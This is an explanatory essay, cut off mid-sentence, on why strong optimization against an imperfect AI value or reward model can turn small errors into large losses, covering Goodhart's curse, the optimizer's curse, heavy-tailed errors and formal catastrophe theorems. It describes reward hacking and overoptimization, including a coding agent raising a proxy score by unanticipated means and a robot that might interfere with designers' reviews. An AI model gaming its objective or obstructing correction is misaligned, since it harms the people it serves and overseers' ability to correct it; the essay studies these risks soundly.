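# Why strong optimization can turn small errors in an AI's values into catastrophe

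## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. One of its oldest arguments is that a small error in an AI system's values can be enough to cause catastrophe. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a system that chooses between options has to work from an approximation, which will be slightly wrong somewhere. The harder the system searches for the option that scores best under that approximation, the more likely it is to choose one that scores well because of the error.

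An option's *true value* is how good it is by the standard the designers care about. A *value model* is any function, learned from data or written by hand, that an AI system uses to score options in place of true value. An option's *proxy score* is the number the value model gives it.

Suppose a health authority wants shorter waits for surgery and uses a value model to score plans. The model is flawed because it counts the people on the official waiting list, who are not exactly the people who need surgery. An official first uses it to choose among three staff proposals. All three shorten the list by treating patients, so the flaw hardly matters, and the official picks the best plan. Later, the authority connects the same model to a program that generates billions of plans and keeps the one with the highest score. One of these plans makes patients renew their referral by post every week and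 removes anyone who misses a renewal from the list. The program picks this plan because it empties the list, even though the patients remain sick.

| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Hire two surgeons | 70 | 71 |
| Open an evening clinic | 62 | 60 |
| Replace the booking software | 55 | 57 |
| Strike patients off for late paperwork | 99 | 4 |

The model was the same in both uses. It would have overrated the paperwork plan on the first day too, but nobody had proposed that plan. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on AI systems that grade other AI systems, explains that a biased evaluator gives a wrong score when used once, but steers the whole process in the wrong direction when used as the goal of an optimization loop.

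### The premises

Spelled out, the argument needs five claims.

1. The value model is accurate on familiar cases, meaning cases like those its designers built and tested it on.
2. A stronger search reaches unfamiliar options.
3. The search keeps whichever option has the highest proxy score.
4. Among unfamiliar options, the highest proxy scores come largely from error in the value model.
5. The resulting loss of true value is very large.

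If all five hold, good behaviour on ordinary cases is weak evidence about what the same value model will do under a much stronger search.

Most of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, who made its two halves separately. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) covers the size of the loss. It argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky supports this with imagined minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece. A mind without boredom finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another pursues the feelings people enjoy without caring whether anything outside corresponds to them, so it feels it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but has no regard for conscious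 experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. "A single blow and all value shatters", he writes, though he adds that this is true of only some single blows.

These examples show less about small errors than they may seem to. Leaving out boredom shortens a description of human values by only a few lines, but it would enormously change how the resulting mind behaves. Yudkowsky also says that he is giving only the conclusion and that his defence of it is scattered through his other posts. He says little in the essay about search. The minds he imagines are already powerful, and he does not ask at what level of power the trouble begins.

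The search half of the argument is called *Goodhart's curse*, a term Yudkowsky coined and an article on the explanatory website Arbital sets out. It combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a company pays programmers by the line of code, for example, the line count soon has less to do with useful work. The optimizer's curse is that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose estimate is too high. If U is the value model and V is true value, U can be high because V is high or because U overestimates V at that point. A system that looks only for high U therefore finds overestimates along with real value, and a wider search gives it more overestimates to find. Because the system is indifferent to V, it sacrifices V wherever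 the two differ, without needing any hostility towards it.

The Arbital article acknowledges that, at the time of writing, nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse occurs, and there are simple cases where it does not. If U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the option with the highest U is still the best available way to get a high V, even though V will usually turn out lower than U. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that the outcome will be disastrous, not just disappointing.

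Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) try to make the terms exact in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They credit Yudkowsky with this use of the word "fragile" and build a formal model around it. Humans assign each state of the world a value f, and training gives the agent its own value function g. Developers cannot guarantee that g equals f, but before releasing the agent they can check that g meets a *proxy condition*, some standard of similarity to f. A number k stands for the agent's optimizing power. At k = 0 the probability of each state is unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability gathers on states that g ranks near the top. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if this process drives the expected value of f to the lowest level possible, whatever the starting probabilities and the details of the optimizer. They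 then ask which proxy conditions are strict enough to rule out every catastrophic g.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, stress that the danger comes from competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it does now. If it acts at random, it may cause a few minor problems, but getting even one change accepted takes skill, so an incompetent agent can do little damage. Suppose the agent instead pursues a score based on the number of outages and the results of simulation tests. Only a very capable agent could find ways to raise that score that nobody running the grid had thought of, and the score and the interests of the grid's customers can diverge when it uses those methods.

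### Where value models come from

Engineers write some value models by hand, such as a count of passed software tests, but most of the ones that matter here are *neural networks*. A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a text, into an output, such as a label or a score. It has a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Training sets the parameters using a *gradient*, a list that gives, for each parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter moved a little. The training program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many times.

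One can also use the same calculation to hold the parameters fixed, find how the score would change if the *input* moved a little, and shift the input towards a higher score. Repeating this is also a strong search, although it improves an input step by step instead of listing billions of candidates.

The *training distribution* is the range of cases a model was trained on, together with how often each kind occurred. In the argument, a case is "familiar" if cases like it were reasonably common in training. The surgery model was trained on many plans for clinics and staffing, but none that shortened the list by removing people from it.

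In *reinforcement learning* a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each one, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more probable. The system's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the text it produces in reply. Since nobody can write a formula for a good reply, developers train a second network to predict which replies people prefer. This network is a *reward model*, which is a value model trained on human or AI judgements and used to train a language model or select among its outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and fit the reward model to them.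 Finally, they rate the language model's outputs with the reward model and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated ones more likely. Lambert calls the resulting reward signal "at best a proxy objective", so developers ordinarily accept some gap between proxy score and true value.

The *baseline policy* is the behaviour a system has before anyone optimizes it against the value model. In Lambert's procedure, this is the language model after the first step. Developers usually save a copy of it for comparison.

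### How to measure the strength of a search

*Optimization strength* is how hard a process pushes towards high proxy scores. Researchers usually measure it in one of three ways, all of which appear in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

The simplest measure of optimization strength is the n in *best-of-n* sampling, where a system draws n outputs from the baseline policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimization.

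Reinforcement learning offers no such n to count, so researchers ask instead how far the policy has moved. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If P is the optimized policy and Q the baseline, then

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where the sum runs over every possible outcome x. Take a system with only two outcomes, a cautious answer and a bold one. The baseline gives the cautious answer 90% of the time and the bold one 10%. Optimization against a value model that favours boldness shifts this to 50% each. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. The unit is the nat. Had the policy stayed where it was, both ratios would equal 1 and the divergence would be zero. If the system came to give the bold answer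 every time, the divergence would reach ln 10, about 2.3, the most this baseline allows. And if P gave any probability to an outcome that Q never produces, the divergence would be infinite. A policy at a finite divergence from its baseline can therefore do only things the baseline already did, however rarely.

Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence for best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.43 nats for a choice among three samples and 19.7 nats for a choice among a billion. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small number of nats can represent an enormous search.

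The remaining measure is the proxy score that the process has reached, which has the advantage of being the quantity the process directly optimizes. KL divergence works well within a single method of optimization, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without adding optimization, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues call the stage at which the proxy score still rises but true value falls *overoptimization*.

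These measures build on an older and more general idea. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target a process hits, meaning the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* converts this fraction to bits by taking its negative logarithm to base 2. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes hits a target of two in eight, which is 2 bits, and reaching the best of a billion is about 30 bits. The result depends on whose ranking is used. In the surgery example, the program achieves about 30 bits of optimization by the value model's ranking, but by the patients' ranking it does worse than a random pick from the staff's proposals.

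### What is open to dispute

None of the five premises is obviously true. A claim that a value model is accurate needs to specify where and in what sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes an error that is small on the tested examples from an error that stays under a fixed bound for every policy the system could adopt. The argument assumes that designers have only the first, weaker kind of accuracy. With the stronger kind, no search could do much harm, because no policy would have a badly inflated score. The argument therefore depends on whether designers can get the stronger kind, or enough of it among the policies a search will reach.

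Whether a search finds unfamiliar options depends on how it generates them. A program that recombines ordinary plans, or a policy that training keeps close to its baseline, may find better options without finding strange ones. Experiments can measure how much of the benefit of optimization remains under such restrictions.

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring option by definition, but it is less clear that a trained agent works this way. A reward model shapes the agent during training, yet the finished agent may not search for whatever the reward model would rate highest. It might instead have acquired habits or aims that the reward happened to reinforce, without pursuing the score itself. The argument also treats the value model as fixed, although developers can in principle collect new judgements on the strange options a search finds and correct the model as they go.

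The outcome depends on what kind of errors real value models make. Mild, evenly spread errors lead to disappointment, as in the normal-distribution case, but a strong search would single out rare, huge overestimates. We can work out mathematically which patterns of error lead to which outcome, but we have to measure a given network to learn which pattern it has.

The size of the loss is perhaps the most contested point. As Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, most known examples of *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and researchers disagree considerably about how likely a catastrophic version is. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small error. An AI system with a slightly odd notion of honesty and one with no notion of boredom both have nearly human values, but it is far from clear that strong optimization would have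 similar results in both cases.

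## How picking the highest score selects for error

An option can get the highest score in a search because it is good or because the value model's score for it happens to be too high. Scores that are too high are therefore more common among winners than among options in general.

### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and showed that it arises even when the estimates are right on average. Their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, has three options worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 options, the gap grows to about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

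The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

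In most searches true value and error both vary from option to option. Let V be an option's true value, X the error and U = V + X the proxy score, and suppose V and X are independent standard normals. A high score then owes as much to error as to value, on average:

$$E[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u = \frac{u}{2}$$

The highest of n draws from a standard normal averages 1.54 for n = 10, 3.24 for n = 1,000 and 4.86 for n = 1,000,000. The standard deviation of scores is √2 times that of true values, so the winning score averages √2 times these numbers. On average, half of the winning score is true value and the rest is error.

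| Options compared | Winning proxy score | Its true value | Its error | Best true value on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As the search widens, the highest score overstates the true value of the chosen option by more and more, but the chosen option still gets better. At every search size, its true value is about 71% of the best available.

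Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian statistics to adjust each estimate before comparing options. Here that means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the system still picks the same option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that regret depends only on which option someone chooses, not on its estimated value. The adjustment can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. An option that scores 6 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 3, while one that scores 5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 4. But developers need to know how large the errors are to make this adjustment, and they usually don't for unfamiliar options.

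The normal case stays fairly harmless even if value and error are correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied jointly normal values and errors with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options that score above a high cutoff m, the expected true value is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The numerator is the covariance between score and true value. If it is at all positive, raising the cutoff keeps raising true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign", although the correlation between score and value among the remaining options falls towards zero.

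A rising curve of this kind compares the chosen option with a random one, which may be worse than doing nothing. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. When the program selected on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than this accuracy. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

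After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. Hu and Tang show mathematically that if all proposals are slightly and equally harmful, and each round uses fresh test questions, performance gradually declines even though every accepted change scores as an improvement. They saw a decline in exploratory runs but not in the larger study they had registered in advance.

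### When extreme errors are common

Picking the highest score does less harm when true value and error are both normally distributed, because extreme values of either are so rare. If they are independent standard normals, a score of 8 is about nine million times as likely to come from a value of 4 and an error of 4 as from a value of 0 and an error of 8. A very high score therefore usually reflects a good option that the value model has also overrated.

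Error is *heavy-tailed* when its extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. A very high score is then more likely to come from one extreme error than from a moderately high value combined with a moderately high error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what follows when value and error are independent. They model optimization as discarding every option that scores below a cutoff t, then raising t without limit. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, it must meet a slightly stronger condition called subexponentiality) and extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Then

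$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V\ge t] = E[V]$$

so the surviving options are no better than randomly chosen ones. If instead the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit.

In this example, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The last column shows the results for a normal error with the same variance.

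| Share of options kept | Mean true value, heavy-tailed error | Mean true value, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 22 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Top 1 in 900 | 0.30 | 1.67 |
| Top 1 in 900,000 | 0.03 | 2.47 |

The two errors look similar under weak selection, so someone who tested only that far would have little reason to worry. But stronger selection removes nearly all of the benefit when the error is heavy-tailed.

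Even when score and value are highly correlated, stricter selection can backfire. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate when this can start if errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. With a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% of options can already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

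"Catastrophic" is a strong word for what Kwa and colleagues proved. When the error is independent of an option's true value, a better option always has a better chance of clearing the cutoff, so the options that clear it can't be worse on average than a random pick. The system loses what it gained from searching and does no better than picking at random, which would be disastrous only if a random pick were.

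### When the error depends on the option

The independence assumption is also unlikely to hold. In the surgery example, the value model overrated the paperwork plan because the plan removed sick people from the list, which is also why it was harmful.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real value models seem to violate the assumption that error is independent of true value, and their own measurements also suggest this. They tested two openly available reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. If the errors were independent, such models should not overoptimize, but Gao and colleagues had seen true value fall when they optimized against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on value, but they say the reward models in the two studies may also have had different tails.

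The reassuring result for light tails can fail if the assumption is weakened even a little. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which V is a standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 for options whose true value lies between −1 and 1, but zero for all others. This value model is unbiased at every level of true value, and it rates the best options perfectly. Yet an option that scores 10 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a huge error, because a true value of 10 is far rarer. However high the cutoff goes, the expected true value of the options that pass never gets far above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the cutoff favours the better options within the mediocre range, so the limit is 1.) If the error had been equally large for every option, expected true value would have grown without limit, so making the value model more accurate about excellent options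 made the outcome worse.

True value can also fall below its starting average. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true value averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable options. As the cutoff rises, expected true value falls to 0. For one setting of the error's tail, options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where true value has no lower limit and worse options are more prone to extreme errors. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but expected true value still falls towards minus infinity under stronger selection.

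These examples are constructed, so they aren't evidence of how often real value models behave this way. But they show that predicting how much harm a search will do requires knowing which options the errors fall on, not just the errors' average size and the shape of their distribution.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four types that Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, had proposed earlier.

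*Regressional* failure is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for an inexact measure also selects for its noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable. When the noise is independent of value, selection at worst fails to increase value.

*Extremal* failure occurs when the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds at very high scores. The model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the world may work differently at those scores. Garrabrant's earlier post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a simple example. The score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, all equally likely, and true value equals the score except at 1,000, where it is 0. The correlation is 0.994. A best-of-10 search picks the worthless option about 1% of the time, and a best-of-10,000 search almost always does.

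*Causal* failure comes from acting on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. Such a shortcut may only waste effort, but it can also be harmful in itself, as when a hospital removes untreated patients from its waiting list to shorten it.

*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with its own aims, who knows the measure and makes high scores coincide with what it wants. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

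Extremal and adversarial failures can be catastrophic because nothing in them limits how bad the top-scoring option is. Causal failures can also be catastrophic, depending on the shortcut. The argument about small errors in an AI system's values relies mostly on extremal failures, because they can happen without an opponent and can go unnoticed in ordinary use.

### A small example of help turning into harm

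*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of extremal failure small enough to calculate by hand, in which a language model has three possible replies to a prompt.

| Reply | Baseline probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true value and 40% an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. Across the baseline's replies, the score and true value correlate at 0.88, so the value model would do well in an ordinary test.

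Now multiply each reply's baseline probability by exp(k × score) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number k sets the optimization strength. (This weighting gives the best trade-off between a high score and a low KL divergence from the baseline.)

| k | Probability of C | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.86 |
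| 100 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The proxy score rises throughout, but true value peaks near k = 28 and then declines. Past about k = 121, the optimized model is worse than the baseline. True value rises before it falls because A outscores B by 0.14, while C outscores A by only 0.02. Moderate optimization eliminates B, but separating C from A to the same degree takes seven times the strength. By then, nearly all the remaining improvement in score comes from replacing A with C, which is a worse reply.

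### Error everywhere and error on average

The stronger kind of accuracy that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish, a fixed bound on the error everywhere, limits the loss from any search, and the proof is short. Suppose the score of every option, without exception, is within e of its true value. Let x̂ be the option with the highest score and x* the option with the highest true value. Then

$$V(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; U(\hat{x}) - e \;\ge\; U(x^*) - e \;\ge\; V(x^*) - 2e$$

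The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest score. The chosen option is therefore within 2e of the best possible. The proof uses no probabilities and holds for any number of options. In Gans's example the largest error is 0.28, for reply A, so the loss can be at most 0.56. The actual loss in the limit is 0.5.

Training doesn't provide this kind of accuracy. It reduces a value model's average error over the training distribution, and rare cases have little effect on that average. In Gans's example, the average size of the error across baseline replies is 0.201. Scoring C perfectly would lower it only to 0.196, but unlimited optimization would then pick the best reply instead of the worst. Training that minimizes only the average error gives little weight to this correction.

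A low average error limits the chosen option's typical error when the search is weak. Suppose the search draws n options from the same distribution the average was taken over, where the mean squared error is δ². The chosen option's squared error can't exceed the sum of all n squared errors, which averages nδ². Its typical error (the square root of its mean square) is therefore at most √n × δ. On a scale of 0 to 100 with δ = 1, this bound is 1.7 points for a choice among three options. For 10,000 options it is 100 points, which is the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. Real errors may be far below the bound, as they are when errors are normally distributed. But for options from outside the training distribution, the average gives no bound at all.

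The same gap appears in work unrelated to powerful AI. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. They built the data so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method, which uses model predictions both to pick assignments and to estimate their benefit, still estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also proved that such false gains can be arbitrarily large even if the model is accurate on held-out data and a second model, trained on separate data, does the evaluation. Separate data removes the effect of random noise, but both models can share a systematic bias that is small on past cases and large on the cases the optimizer prefers. The refugees in the simulation are no worse off than under random assignment, so it shows how optimization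 can produce false promises but doesn't show it causing a disaster.

The 2e bound assumes more accuracy than safety requires. The loss from choosing x̂ over x* is never more than the error on x̂ minus the error on x*. So underrating a terrible option does no harm, however large the error. A value model can be badly wrong about most of the options a search might reach and still lead to a good choice, as long as it doesn't greatly overrate any bad option or greatly underrate all of the good ones.

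## What has been proved about small errors and large losses

If a value model's error stays within a small fixed limit on every option, the resulting loss is at most twice that limit, even with an unlimited search. Any proof that a small error can cause a large loss must therefore use a weaker sense of "small." The value model might leave something out, for example, or be badly wrong in only a few cases.

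### Leaving an attribute out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, such as happiness or beauty, each a number with a lowest possible value. Raising any attribute increases true value but also uses more resources. Only states that stay within a fixed limit on resources are possible, so the attributes compete. The value model computes a proxy score from only some of the attributes. A robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy score is as high as it can go.

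Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the score includes, and raise the score, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be of any size. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any given level. (Formally, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set, for every u.) Then for every level u, full optimization pushes true value to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof starts from the possible states worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can still get a higher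 score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a counted one. The highest scores therefore belong to states worth less than u.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates the model with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the value model counts only happiness. The best possible state has x = y = 3.32 and a true value of 6.64. Neth sets the minimum beauty at 0, and the other two rows show the results for lower minimums.

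| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the end | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the first row and the last, the robot gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness.

Neth has two objections to the second theorem. The first is that it guarantees a disaster only if some omitted attribute can fall very far, and perhaps none can. For example, if beauty can't go below 0 and the world starts at x = y = 2, optimization raises true value from 4 to 4.25. The second is that the compactness condition is too demanding, because it excludes any true value that has a lower limit. Leaving something out can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

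Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Combined with the first theorem, this condition implies that full optimization leaves the world worse than it was. It requires only that people can rank states as better or worse, not that true value is a precise quantity.

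This version is easier to assess because it depends on a factual question, whether the designers left out anything whose complete loss no gain elsewhere could make up for. But it still assumes that the robot can always raise its score by reducing the omitted attribute. If the value model stopped rewarding happiness above some level, the first theorem would no longer apply. Neth also points out that these results concern the long run and don't establish how soon the harm begins. And ignoring something completely is not obviously a small error, as with Yudkowsky's mind without boredom.

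Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that designers can avoid the loss by changing the value model while the AI is optimizing. In their example, a company ranks posts for its users. True value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The value model counts only revenue and engagement quality.

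| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, revenue and engagement are the right things to count, because spending a little more of the budget on them adds more true value than spending it elsewhere. Midway, all four attributes are equally worth improving, and any further optimization does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that designers regularly review the value model and count whichever attributes currently add the most true value per unit of budget. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world only a little between reviews, true value rises at every step until the most valuable attributes are equally worth improving. If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes constant, a version of this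 procedure reaches the best possible state.

These conditions are hard to meet because designers must understand true value well enough to tell which attributes currently matter most, and the robot must not interfere with the reviews. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

### Being wrong in rare cases

Cross and colleagues study value models that are right almost everywhere. In their setup, f is true value, and an agent with value model g and optimizing power k shifts probability towards the states that g ranks highest. They call the rule for shifting probability an *optimizer*. One example is the exponential weighting in Gans's three-reply calculation, and another is a rule that jumps to the top-ranked state.

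For a given level η, the value model g is *η-catastrophic* if

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty} E_{\Omega_k(g,p)}[f(x)] \le \eta$$

for every optimizer Ω and every set of starting probabilities p. In words, true value ends up at η or below however the agent optimizes. If η is the lowest value f can take, g is simply called catastrophic.

The simplest case has finitely many states, each with a value between 0 and 1. Before release, developers check that g differs from f on at most a share β of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as a perfect 1, a catastrophic g can pass this check whenever β allows even one mistake. To prove this, they change the worst state's score to 1. Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches.

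| Switches | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The value model is wrong about one state in four when there are two switches. Twenty switches give about a million states, and a single mistake among them can still be catastrophic. The check can be looser if people consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic value model g must then also score all of those states too low.

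In the second case the world's state is a point in a box with n dimensions, and f and g vary continuously across it. Developers check that g is within α of f except with probability β. Cross and colleagues prove that, however small α and β are, some catastrophic g passes this check. They start with a copy of f, flatten its highest peaks slightly, and add a thin spike that reaches 1 at the worst state. They also add a thin dip elsewhere, so that g still covers the full range from 0 to 1. Making the spike thinner lowers the chance that a test will land on it, but the spike remains the highest point of g. A test of average error fails for the same reason.

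In both cases, the error is "small" in the sense that it is rare, but the value model is as wrong about the crash as it could be. A limit on the error in every state would rule out such a large error, but developers can't establish that limit by testing a sample of states.

A spike that is hard to find by testing is also hard to find by random search. In ten dimensions, a spike with a radius of 0.05 fills about one part in four trillion of the box. A million random tests would almost certainly miss it, and so would a search through a million random states. This difficulty doesn't affect the theorem, which lets optimizing power grow without limit. In practice, the danger is greatest when the search covers far more options than the test did, or is somehow guided towards the spike.

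### Valuing the right things at the wrong rates

A value model might also include everything people care about but get the trade-offs wrong. In Cross and colleagues' third case, both f and g rise whenever any attribute rises, and the attributes can't grow without limit. Optimization then rules out pure waste, because it always leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

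But for any state on the frontier, some value model of this kind ranks it above all others. To prove this, Cross and colleagues construct a surface that touches the set of possible states only at that state, and then a value model that gives every point on the surface the same score. True value can therefore fall as low as the worst state on the frontier, but no lower. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might serve as many meals as possible with satisfaction at zero, since that state is also on the frontier.

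The theorem reaches its worst cases by allowing any trade-offs, including ones that are very far from correct, so it doesn't show that slightly wrong trade-offs are dangerous. Suppose true value is 2a + b, the value model is a + 2b, and the two attributes can add up to at most 10. The best state is a = 10, which is worth 20, but the agent picks b = 10, which is worth 10. If true value is instead 1.01a + b and the value model is a + 1.01b, the agent still picks b = 10, but it loses only about 1% of the available value.

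Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic value models exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the spiked function as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict check to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each function. Assuming that training favours functions that short programs can compute would not settle these probabilities, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any given function as high or low as one likes.

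Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers should limit optimization anyway. Every trained model contains some error, because networks have limited size, data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best settings. They argue that without a mathematical description of these errors, nobody can distinguish them from the kind that become disastrous under strong optimization. Their claim that every model has errors is hard to deny, but being unable to rule out a spike is not a reason to expect one. We can learn more about whether to expect one from experiments on real networks than from an existence proof.

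### How much information a safe objective needs

In their paper on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues come closer to a claim about likelihood. They treat the designers' preferences and the environment as random and calculate how well an agent does on average. Their results apply to *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. An AI system trained to imitate human actions has a different kind of objective.

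They compare the agent's performance with two reference levels. *Contemporary value* is the best average result that a policy can achieve if it was chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. *Primordial value* is the best average result when an agent knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a value model that contains no information about the environment or the designers' preferences. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

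Marklund and colleagues have in mind situations where primordial value is close to zero and contemporary value is well above it. They set a safety threshold V† between the two and call performance below it catastrophic. If the agent fully optimizes its value model and still stays above the threshold, they prove that

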